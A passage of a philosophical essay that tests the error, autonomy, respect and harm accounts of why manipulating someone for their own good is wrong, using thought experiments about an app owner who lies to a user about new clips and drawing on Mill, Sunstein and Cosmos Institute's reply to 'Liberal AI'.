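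Mill's argument is a reason not to steer people when whoever is steering them is likely to be wrong. It is less clear whether the likelihood of error also explains what is wrong with manipulating someone for their own good. Two thought experiments help to separate these objections.

Suppose a new owner of Ana's app never misjudges what is good for her. On nights when she would be better off asleep, and only on those nights, he tells her there are no new clips. This is a lie, but it always does her good, and she never finds out.

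Now suppose the owner often errs, but every morning Ana learns whether he lied to her and why. If the lie harmed her, he makes up for it in full.

Ana seems to have a complaint against both the infallible owner and the owner who is always found out, and she could reasonably object even to the lies that helped her. This suggests that manipulators' mistakes, and their victims' inability to correct them, don't fully explain why manipulation is wrong.

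In a passage that Sunstein quotes, Hayek wrote that if there were omniscient people, there would be little case for liberty. Sunstein disagrees, and doubts that Hayek believed it.

#### Autonomy

On an autonomy account, both owners wrong Ana by taking over a decision that was hers to make. *Brave New Nudge*, Cosmos Institute's reply to *Liberal AI*, finds this idea in Mill too. It quotes his view that our powers of judgement improve only with use, and argues that someone who always follows a reliable choice engine could get excellent results while losing the ability to judge for herself. As evidence, it cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which school students with access to ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work and 17% worse in later exams without it. The study shows that help can improve performance while reducing learning, though schoolwork is quite different from choosing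 a video.

This version of the argument does not quite work against the infallible owner. If practice in making decisions is good for Ana, an owner who never errs will let her decide whenever the practice is worth more than the sleep. An owner who ignored the value of practice would be wrong about what is good for her. To object to the infallible owner, a defender of autonomy has to say that Ana has a right to govern her own life whether or not exercising it benefits her. The lie violates that right on the first night, long before her judgement could weaken. If she finds out the next morning, she can take back control only over later nights.

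#### Respect

According to an account based on respect, manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as something to manage instead of someone to reason with. The owner could have told Ana that she would regret staying up. Instead, he gave her a false belief that would produce the same result. The account explains why she can complain about the lies even though they helped her, and why honest advice does not wrong her even when it is bad.

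Much ordinary influence doesn't give people reasons, which is a difficulty for the appeal to respect. The top clip in a feed gets more attention because it is at the top, and some clip has to be there. A defender of respect can answer that the test is whether the influence depends on concealment. Ana could learn how the app orders her clips and still find the order acceptable, but the lie would stop working as soon as she knew about it. By this test, both owners act wrongly, but a feed can still have some order. The test is less decisive about secret changes to the weights, many of which would work just as well if the company announced them.

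#### Harm

Someone who thinks that only harm makes an act wrong has to say that the infallible owner does not wrong Ana. The best defence of this view is that our intuitions come from a world without infallible manipulators. Real owners who feel certain that they know best are often mistaken, so a firm rule against manipulation prevents more harm than case-by-case judgement would. We naturally feel that breaking such a rule is wrong, even in an invented case where it does no harm.

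The harm can also last beyond one evening. If Ana learns that the owner lies to her, she may stop believing the app when it tells her the truth. Cosmos Institute adds that people who get used to deferring to a benevolent system become easier for a manipulative one to exploit. These are good objections to the owner who is always found out, because making up for each lie doesn't restore trust. They don't apply to the infallible owner, who would already have taken any such harm into account.

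The account based on respect fits both thought experiments best, because it explains Ana's complaint without needing a hidden harm. A defender of the harm account can still reject the intuition behind that complaint, and the thought experiments cannot prove that intuition right. Either way, Mill's point about error explains why benevolent manipulation is unwise and why rules against it are sensible, but not what is wrong with manipulation that succeeds.

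Most changes to a feed involve no lie, so the risk of error matters more in these cases than in those of the two owners. If a company tells Ana that it will show her less comedy after midnight and lets her switch the change off, it has largely answered the objections from autonomy and respect, but it may still be wrong about what is good for her.
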